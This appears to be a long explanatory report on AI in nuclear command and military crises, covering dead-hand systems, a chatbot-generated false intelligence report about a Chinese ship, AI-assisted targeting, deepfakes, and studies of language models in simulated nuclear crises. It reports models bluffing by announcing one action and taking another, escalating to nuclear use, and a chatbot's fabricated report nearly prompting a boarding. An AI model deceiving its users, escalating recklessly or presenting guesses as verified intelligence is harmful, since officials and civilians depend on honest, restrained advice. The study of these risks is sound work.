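A *decapitating strike* is meant to kill a country's leaders and cut their communications before they can order retaliation. Second-strike capability depends on the chain of command as well as the weapons, because even missiles that survived an attack would not be launched without an order.

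The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system did nothing until someone activated it. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether there was still a working link to the leadership. If there was no link, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous because a human still made the final decision. They think some form of it may still be active.

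Perimeter was safer than an automatic response to early warning would have been. The false alarm of 1983 could not have triggered it, because there were no explosions. But an accidental nuclear explosion or a terrorist bomb in Moscow could have met both of its tests, since it would have registered on the sensors and might have cut the link to the leadership. The official in the bunker would then have had to decide with very little information.

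Supporters argue that a dead hand prevents war by making it pointless for an enemy to kill a country's leaders. It might also relieve the pressure to launch on warning, since leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths can wait. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz report that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own version. Lowther and McGiffin worry that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave a president too little time to respond.

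A government can also guard against decapitation without relying on a computer, by authorising officers in advance to launch if they lose contact with their leaders. But an officer may use that authority when he should not. Perimeter reduced this danger by withholding the authority until its sensors had detected an explosion and communications with the leaders had failed.

A dead hand makes nuclear war less likely only if it prevents more attacks than it launches by mistake. Suppose the yearly chance of a decapitating strike is 1 in 10,000 and an automated system halves it. If the system also has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the total risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2.5 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but no test could show that a real system would launch by mistake less than once in 5,000 years. Leaving the system off in peacetime would reduce the chance of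 a mistaken launch, but the system would then offer no protection against a surprise attack.

Replacing Perimeter's fixed rules with machine learning would increase the danger, because engineers find it harder to work out why a trained system reached its conclusion. Hackers might trigger an automated system to start a war between two other countries, or disable it before an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that states should avoid using AI for automated retaliation. Almost all the scholars Schwartz and Horowitz review, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions on nuclear use.

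### Would a computer make nuclear threats more believable?

A state could also use automation to take territory. A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling's solution was for a state to raise the risk of a war that neither side wants, to frighten the other into giving way. The usual comparison is with two drivers heading straight for each other, one of whom wins by throwing his steering wheel out of the car. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating the launch decision works the same way. A computer will carry out a threat that no sane leader would, unless it is programmed to weigh the costs.

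They tested this with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, humans decide whether to launch. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order.

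In September 2023, 800 British adults each read one of two versions of a Russian nuclear threat, only one of which was automated. Those who read the automated version put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack, if NATO crossed Putin's line, about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of each group supported military action. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, automation did not make people feel more threatened by Russia or more willing to spend money on defence.

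The first survey explicitly told people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat more inclined to back down, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order. Their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. They put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 per cent in both cases, so greater credibility cannot explain the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in charge, the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Since each MP read both versions,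 some may also have reacted to the obvious contrast between them.

The results show that automation might strengthen a threat somewhat, at least when people are certain the system is switched on. A real government would have to wonder whether the system existed, whether it worked and whether Putin could still stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz expect even partial belief in the system to have some effect, but they did not test this.

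The main objection is that any extra credibility comes with a greater risk of accidents. Members of the public thought a mistaken launch was over 13 points more likely with the automated system, while the MPs saw no significant difference. Fear of an accident could help the state making the threat by giving the other side another reason to back down, but an accident would be just as disastrous for Russia.

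Automation is dangerous even if the computer never makes a mistake. Suppose NATO would back down 50 per cent of the time if Putin kept the decision and 59 per cent of the time if he gave it to a computer, the same gain as among MPs. Suppose also that if NATO stood firm, Putin would carry out his threat only one time in ten. With Putin in control, the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.50 × 0.10, or 5 per cent. With the computer in control, it is 41 per cent, because the computer attacks whenever NATO stands firm. Automation would raise Russia's chance of success by nine points and make a nuclear attack about eight times as likely. A leader who saw this would be tempted to announce an automated system but secretly keep a way to stop it. Other governments would suspect this, which would weaken the threat.

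### Safeguards for command systems

Several proposals aim to turn human control from a promise into working procedures. One is the *fail-safe review*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as a regular, independent and comprehensive check that nuclear systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Reviewers can trace where AI has entered a system and what depends on it. Such a review might have discovered before November 1979 that test software could reach the live warning display. But a review describes the system only as it is on the day of the review, and developers update AI often. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also warns that reviewers can no longer assume that a system will behave largely as its designers intended or that it can be tested adequately.

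Exercises can uncover problems that do not appear on a wiring diagram, such as a display that officers misread or a recommendation that nobody dares to question. But Shanahan considers them crucial but insufficient because, he points out, no current simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis. Exercises could also miss sabotage. If an enemy tampered with the training data so that the software ignored one kind of attack, the software might pass every exercise that did not include that attack.

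Governments could also limit what AI is allowed to do. Kimball proposes keeping AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This would prevent an error or a hacker from causing a launch without human action, but it would not stop a president who believed a false report from ordering one. He would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets before or during a war. That would keep algorithms from drawing up the president's options, although human planners might still rely on AI to locate targets.

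Such limits also need to cover more than purely nuclear systems. According to Kimball, the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, so a fault in software meant for conventional war could affect nuclear forces. Russia is also developing nuclear-armed underwater drones that steer themselves, so a person could order a launch without controlling what the drone did afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky because the technology still has trouble identifying objects reliably and resisting cyberattacks.

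A two-source rule would bar officers from acting on an AI system's warning until they had confirmed it from a source that shared neither its data nor its software. It would build on the American practice of seeking both satellite and radar data before calling something an attack. The rule would catch a broken sensor, a faulty chip or false data planted in one system, but not a flaw common to both sources, which could arise if two contractors built their software on the same commercial model. Waiting for radar also takes up about half of a missile's flight from Russia, so leaders might abandon the rule in the kind of crisis it was meant for. The rule would not work for an AI system's judgement of what an enemy intends, which no second sensor can confirm.

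All of these measures depend on each government checking itself. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and he calls for independent audits. Reports would at least expose disagreements about what counts as human control, but a state could leave out whatever it wanted to hide. He also wants governments to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Doing so would give leaders time to discover that a warning was false. Other countries could not verify the change from a statement alone, but it would protect the state that made it even if rivals doubted that the change was real.

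## False intelligence and faster decisions in a crisis

Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons cover the order to use them, and the broadest promises also cover the information behind that order. They do not cover the ordinary military decisions that can lead two nuclear-armed states into a crisis in which a leader considers giving that order. AI already affects some of those decisions. It can introduce errors into intelligence reports, help people fabricate recordings, and lead officers to act sooner than they otherwise would.

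### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but US forces prepared to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

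The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), citing CNN, reports that the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

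Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft took off and armed teams got ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had produced its central claim. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage.

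The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Officers trust a standard intelligence report partly because they assume that trained people have checked it, and here a chatbot's guess appeared in the same format. The chatbot had also merged the manifest with the intercepts, so its conclusion could look as though both supported it. To check, an officer would have needed to see the two sources separately.

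All of this comes from anonymous sources. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that four people described the episode to CNN, but attributes the detail about armed personnel to two of them. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that the public also does not know how officials discovered the error. If a routine check caught it, the military has a safeguard that works, though very late, but the next false report may get through if this one was caught only because an officer happened to be suspicious.

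The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). In China, the state-run Global Times carried comments from analysts but no government statement. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants China and the United States to set up ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises. He thinks they could do this without sharing military models or sensitive data.

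It is unclear whether boarding the ship would have started a war. The United States made a similar mistake about a Chinese ship in 1993, without AI. American officials were sure that the container ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy followed it for weeks. The governments eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, and the inspectors found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic.

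Given that precedent, a bitter quarrel also looks more likely than a war in 2026. But an armed boarding is more dangerous than an agreed inspection, because the crew might resist and someone might be shot. China also has a much stronger navy than it had in 1993, and American forces were already fighting in the region. Even if someone had died on the ship, leaders in Washington and Beijing would have had to make several more decisions before either side used nuclear weapons.

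### What AI adds to an old problem

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, found the story easy to believe because she had been an air force intelligence officer early in her career. She told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on.

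Some research supports her. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on them even when they know the results are wrong. Researchers at Princeton found that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user creates false confidence. This tendency could easily mislead an analyst who already suspected a ship, although nobody has published what the analyst in this case asked.

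A more accurate AI tool could still produce more false alarms if it lets analysts write many more reports. In an invented example, analysts write 1,000 reports a year and five are badly wrong. If AI halves the error rate but lets the same analysts write 4,000 reports, ten will be badly wrong. Each report will also get a quarter of the scrutiny unless the military hires more people to check them.

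CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before but did not say how many. Schuler adds that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. AI adoption has been quick. In May 2024, Microsoft had only just announced that it would offer OpenAI's GPT-4 on top-secret networks, and the product still needed accreditation, according to Fortune (2024). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force.

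### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. Estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to at least 175, the figure in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The United States was reportedly trying to hit a military base nearby.

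Iran has no nuclear weapons, but the strike is the best-documented case of a serious mistake in a campaign that relied on AI for targeting. The main system was Maven, built by the American company Palantir to combine intelligence data and support commanders' decisions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. According to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI tools to make decisions faster but insisted that humans always had the final say on targets.

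Many people therefore suspected that AI had chosen the school. Most of the evidence since then points to old data instead. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of American reporting, gives the fullest description of the Pentagon's internal findings. US intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Los Angeles Times also identified the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures. Any planner using the main database would have inherited the error, with or without AI.

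In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, who they said had overlooked subtle changes that AI would probably have noticed. Some analysts may have missed the changes, but at least one person noticed them. Image-recognition software would have helped only if someone had run it on recent pictures and sent the result to the people choosing targets.

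According to Libnanews (2026), CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date, and had approved strikes that included the one on the school. CNN cited three sources. If they are right, people ignored a correct warning from a computer. The story of the missing note could also be true, because a warning that a file is old doesn't tell anyone that the building is now a school.

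AI still had a part in the failure. The Pentagon's investigators listed overreliance on it among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old images. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding gaps in it, so those staff were relying on a check that the company did not think it had to provide. This is automation bias. None of the reported findings describe Maven itself mistaking a school for a barracks. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) blames AI in its headline but also lists old intelligence and cuts to the office that works to protect civilians.

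Keating reports that Palantir later changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. That should help with contradictions between files the system can read, but the recheck would not have found the 2019 note unless someone had also connected the two databases.

The speed of the campaign probably made such mistakes harder to catch. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but analysts had prepared large target lists before the war, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each. The evidence of hurried checks is more direct in Gaza, where Israeli intelligence staff reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds verifying some AI-proposed targets, according to The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026).

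The Pentagon opened its investigation in March but had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility, so most of what is known about the cause comes from leaks.

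A mistake like this has killed citizens of a nuclear-armed state before. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong. The databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. Crowds in China attacked American diplomatic buildings, and Beijing broke off military contacts but did not retaliate with force.

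### Fabricated media in the India–Pakistan crisis

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Fabricated stories and images spread throughout the fighting. In one *deepfake*, a realistic recording made with AI, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat found that the video was altered footage of a 2024 press conference. Hundreds of thousands of people saw it on X, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine.

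Much of the false news could be produced without AI. Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi and that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest after a coup. The Washington Post later reported that a journalist had received the coup story in a WhatsApp message from India's state broadcaster. Other people posted old war footage or clips from video games.

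The rumour with the most obvious nuclear danger was that India had bombed a site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, where many analysts believe the country keeps nuclear weapons, and caused a radiation leak. India's air force denied hitting the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Pakistan's leaders were unlikely to be fooled, because they could telephone the site. Leaders would find it harder to check a fake recording of an enemy general ordering preparations for an attack, and they might have to decide how to respond before their intelligence services could tell them whether it was real.

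Some evidence suggests that fabricated material reached senior officials. On 15 May, five days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that the Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force the undisputed king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn had already found that the Telegraph front page with this claim was fake. Dar had been one of Washington's main contacts during the crisis. But the fake page flattered Pakistan and the fighting was over, so his mistake had no military effect.

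A more alarming example predates today's AI. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a fake news story in which an Israeli minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and the incident went no further.

Nobody has shown that a fabricated image or recording changed a military decision in May 2025, but this is weak evidence that none did, since both governments keep their deliberations secret. Fabrications can also affect leaders indirectly, through voters who demand revenge for an attack that never happened. In May 2025 they may even have made it easier to stop the fighting, because many people on each side believed that their country had won.

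### Does AI leave leaders less time?

AI can shorten the time between collecting intelligence and acting on it. In the Second World War and the Vietnam War, up to six months could pass between an aerial photograph and a bombing mission, according to a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026). Critics worry that leaders in a crisis will have to decide as fast as the machines do. But faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide by getting them the facts sooner.

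The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the classic example of a crisis in which having more time to decide helped. An American spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites on 14 October, analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October. He did not have to respond publicly until 22 October. Many of his advisers first favoured an air strike, but over those six days he settled on a naval blockade. Kennedy later said that if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably have chosen less prudently. The fast analysis also helped, because if it had taken a week, he might have had to decide with the missiles ready to fire.

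The time leaders have to think is the time until they must act, minus the time their analysts need. In a hypothetical crisis, a rival could attack 24 hours after the first signs of preparation, and analysts need 12 hours to interpret those signs, which leaves leaders 12 hours. If AI cuts the analysis to two hours, they have 22. But if the rival also uses AI and can now attack within six hours, they have only four. Whether leaders gain or lose time depends on whether AI shortens their side's analysis by more than it shortens the rival's preparations. AI can do little to speed up the movement of ships, troops and fuel for an attack.

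The case of the Chinese ship is an exception to this pattern because no enemy was about to attack. A cargo ship covers roughly 350 nautical miles a day, so unless this one was close to port, officials probably had hours to ask where the claim about its cargo came from. But they seem to have started preparing the operation as soon as they had the report. When people act on a false report immediately, faster analysis only leads them to make the mistake sooner.

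Faster analysis helps when outside events set a fixed deadline and someone is assigned to use the extra hours for checking. It also helps when waiting carries little risk, as it does for a state whose submarines would survive an attack. It hurries leaders when they fear that the other side will move first, when the target may soon disappear, or when AI produces more decisions than people have time for. A commander with ten hours can spend an hour on each of ten targets, but only 36 seconds on each of 1,000.

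AI might also help people hold back from using force. Chinese researchers have built a system that helps coastguard commanders judge whether another vessel is passing through, fishing or deliberately harassing them. In computer simulations, it cut the risk of a coastguard ship using lethal weapons from 0.3 per cent to zero, according to Marine Insight's *Chinese AI System Cuts Simulated Coastguard Weapons-Use Risk From 0.3% To Zero*. At the old rate, a batch of 1,000 simulated encounters would include about three uses of weapons on average, and about one in twenty such batches would include none by chance, so the result means little unless it comes from several thousand runs. Real crews may also behave differently from simulated ones. The system could make a clash more likely if it mistook a fishing boat for a hostile vessel.

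Governments have often shown restraint without any such tool. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military tracked the missile, and its government protested but did not strike back. Optimists can reasonably expect the same caution to catch most of AI's errors, as it did with the Chinese ship. But Pakistan could see that a single missile had landed and done little damage, while the officials planning to board the ship had only a report, and the aircraft were already in the air when someone checked it.

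## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A language model can affect a crisis by supplying a false fact, as the chatbot did in the case of the Chinese ship, or by giving advice, for example when a staff officer asks it to compare possible responses to an enemy's move. Governments' promises of human control still allow such advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he said models already advise human strategists, and he expects them to do so more often. Since 2024, he and other researchers have put language models into invented crises to see what they would choose or recommend.

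### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, put five models in charge of invented countries. In each run, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, according to Elbaum and Panter (2025), who reused the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. All five models escalated, in ways the researchers found hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more answers like the ones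 they prefer.

Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues had language models and 214 national security experts play through the same crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. Models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario substantially affected their choices. It made no significant difference whether the researchers told a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", so the models were poor at simulating particular people.

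### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more warheads and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of its rivals and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

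On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and separately chose its real one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced on 72 to 75 per cent of turns, and Gemini on 50 per cent. Claude reliably did what it had announced at lower levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

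The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. Each played 14 times, counting the game against its own copy twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

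The study's best-known result is that at least one side reached the level of tactical use, meaning a limited nuclear strike on a military target, in 95 per cent of games. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to a different finding, that both sides made nuclear signals, also in 95 per cent of games.

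The figure for tactical use is probably too high, for two reasons. Payne's scale places a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything still counts under "tactical use or higher". He reports three such threats made before any nuclear use. The program also caused accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even just signalling, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

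Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from this rule. It had chosen several tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, which it did once. Payne reports this clearly, but his table gives GPT-5.2 the highest rate of all-out war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that the published totals include them as if the models had chosen them. The objection is fair. Random accidents are a sensible way to test how a player reacts to a mistake, but they don't measure the player's willingness to start a nuclear war.

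### Deadlines and concessions

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. In one of those wins, it was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

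Deadlines may not explain all of this, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, each side was told that its enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". This was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. But on average, Claude and Gemini escalated about as much with a deadline as without one, so neither the deadlines nor the scenarios had the same effect on every model.

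Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose one in any game, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. After a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time.

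Payne calls the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is the rules of his game.

### How the rules rewarded escalation

The side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory, in proportion to the difference in severity. A lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear weapons reduced both sides' forces, but the score didn't count deaths. A model that conceded would normally lose territory, and one that launched an all-out attack while its opponent held back could win, so it is not surprising that no model conceded.

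But the rules do not fully explain the models' behavior, because GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the open-ended games and lost them all. Payne suspects that training with human feedback made it reluctant to escalate until defeat seemed certain, although he can't verify this from outside OpenAI.

A small experiment by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also suggests that a simulation's rules can lead AI players to escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without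 any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

The experiment included only a few runs of each version, so it cannot prove that the goal caused the escalation. It also can't explain the difference from Payne's results, because the players had more freedom in both their goals and their moves. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one crisis, varying these two factors separately, which would settle much of the argument at little expense.

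Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame models' escalation on the texts they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts private. A model trained on public documents would learn the exaggeration. This explanation is plausible, but models trained on the same kind of texts played League and Dawson's first two games, which ended peacefully. Perhaps models learn both restraint and aggression from these texts, and the task determines which they show.

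### Single answers to real-world questions

The largest test of nuclear advice so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), produced much calmer results. It used 151 scenarios with no winner and no opponent that responded. About half were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The others dealt with arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another state from building them. Changing which country faced the decision and adding sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

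In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

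The models also answered inconsistently, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer would not notice this after asking only once, but could keep asking to get a forceful recommendation. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of suggesting a nuclear option each time, three attempts give a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one.

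The models' answers varied widely depending on which country they were advising. On average across all the models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea included a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since some of the difference may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early if India invades. In a sample of answers that the researchers read, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

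Even so, the pattern could cause trouble if analysts used a model to predict an enemy's actions. A model that overestimated North Korea's willingness to use nuclear weapons would make North Korean exercises look more dangerous, which could push the United States and South Korea towards striking first.

More alarming wording had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models. When the added sentences suggested a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

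Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most of the others. GLM and Gemini refused about 70 per cent of the time. These refusals partly reflect the format, which allowed only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject both options. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

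### Why the results differ so much

Language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games but in under 2 per cent of the benchmark's answers. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of whole games and the second a share of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both sides moved each turn, so a typical game had about 31 choices. One nuclear strike was enough to put a game in the 95 per cent. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or something more severe in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

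Suppose every choice in a game has the same chance of being a nuclear strike, regardless of what came before. The chance of at least one strike in 31 choices is:

P(at least one strike) = 1 − (1 − p)³¹

If p is 10 per cent, the result is 96 per cent, almost exactly what Payne found. If p is 1.9 per cent, the highest rate of nuclear use in the benchmark, the result is about 45 per cent. So even a model that recommends nuclear use in one answer out of 50 could lead to it in nearly half of all long crises, if someone always followed its advice. The real calculation is more complicated, since one strike makes another more likely.

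The remaining difference comes from the task. Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent that was also escalating, and they could see that they were losing territory by holding back. In the benchmark, models gave one recommendation and never saw what happened next. A model advising officials in a real crisis would be in a situation somewhere between these two. Officials would ask for advice repeatedly as the situation changed, and they would have goals and deadlines, as there were when the models in Payne's and League and Dawson's games escalated most. But they would also care about deaths and could accept a draw.

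### Asking in Japanese

The language a prompt is written in can also change the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game. He presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but he did not mention civilians or ethics. He tested each model 30 times in each situation and language.

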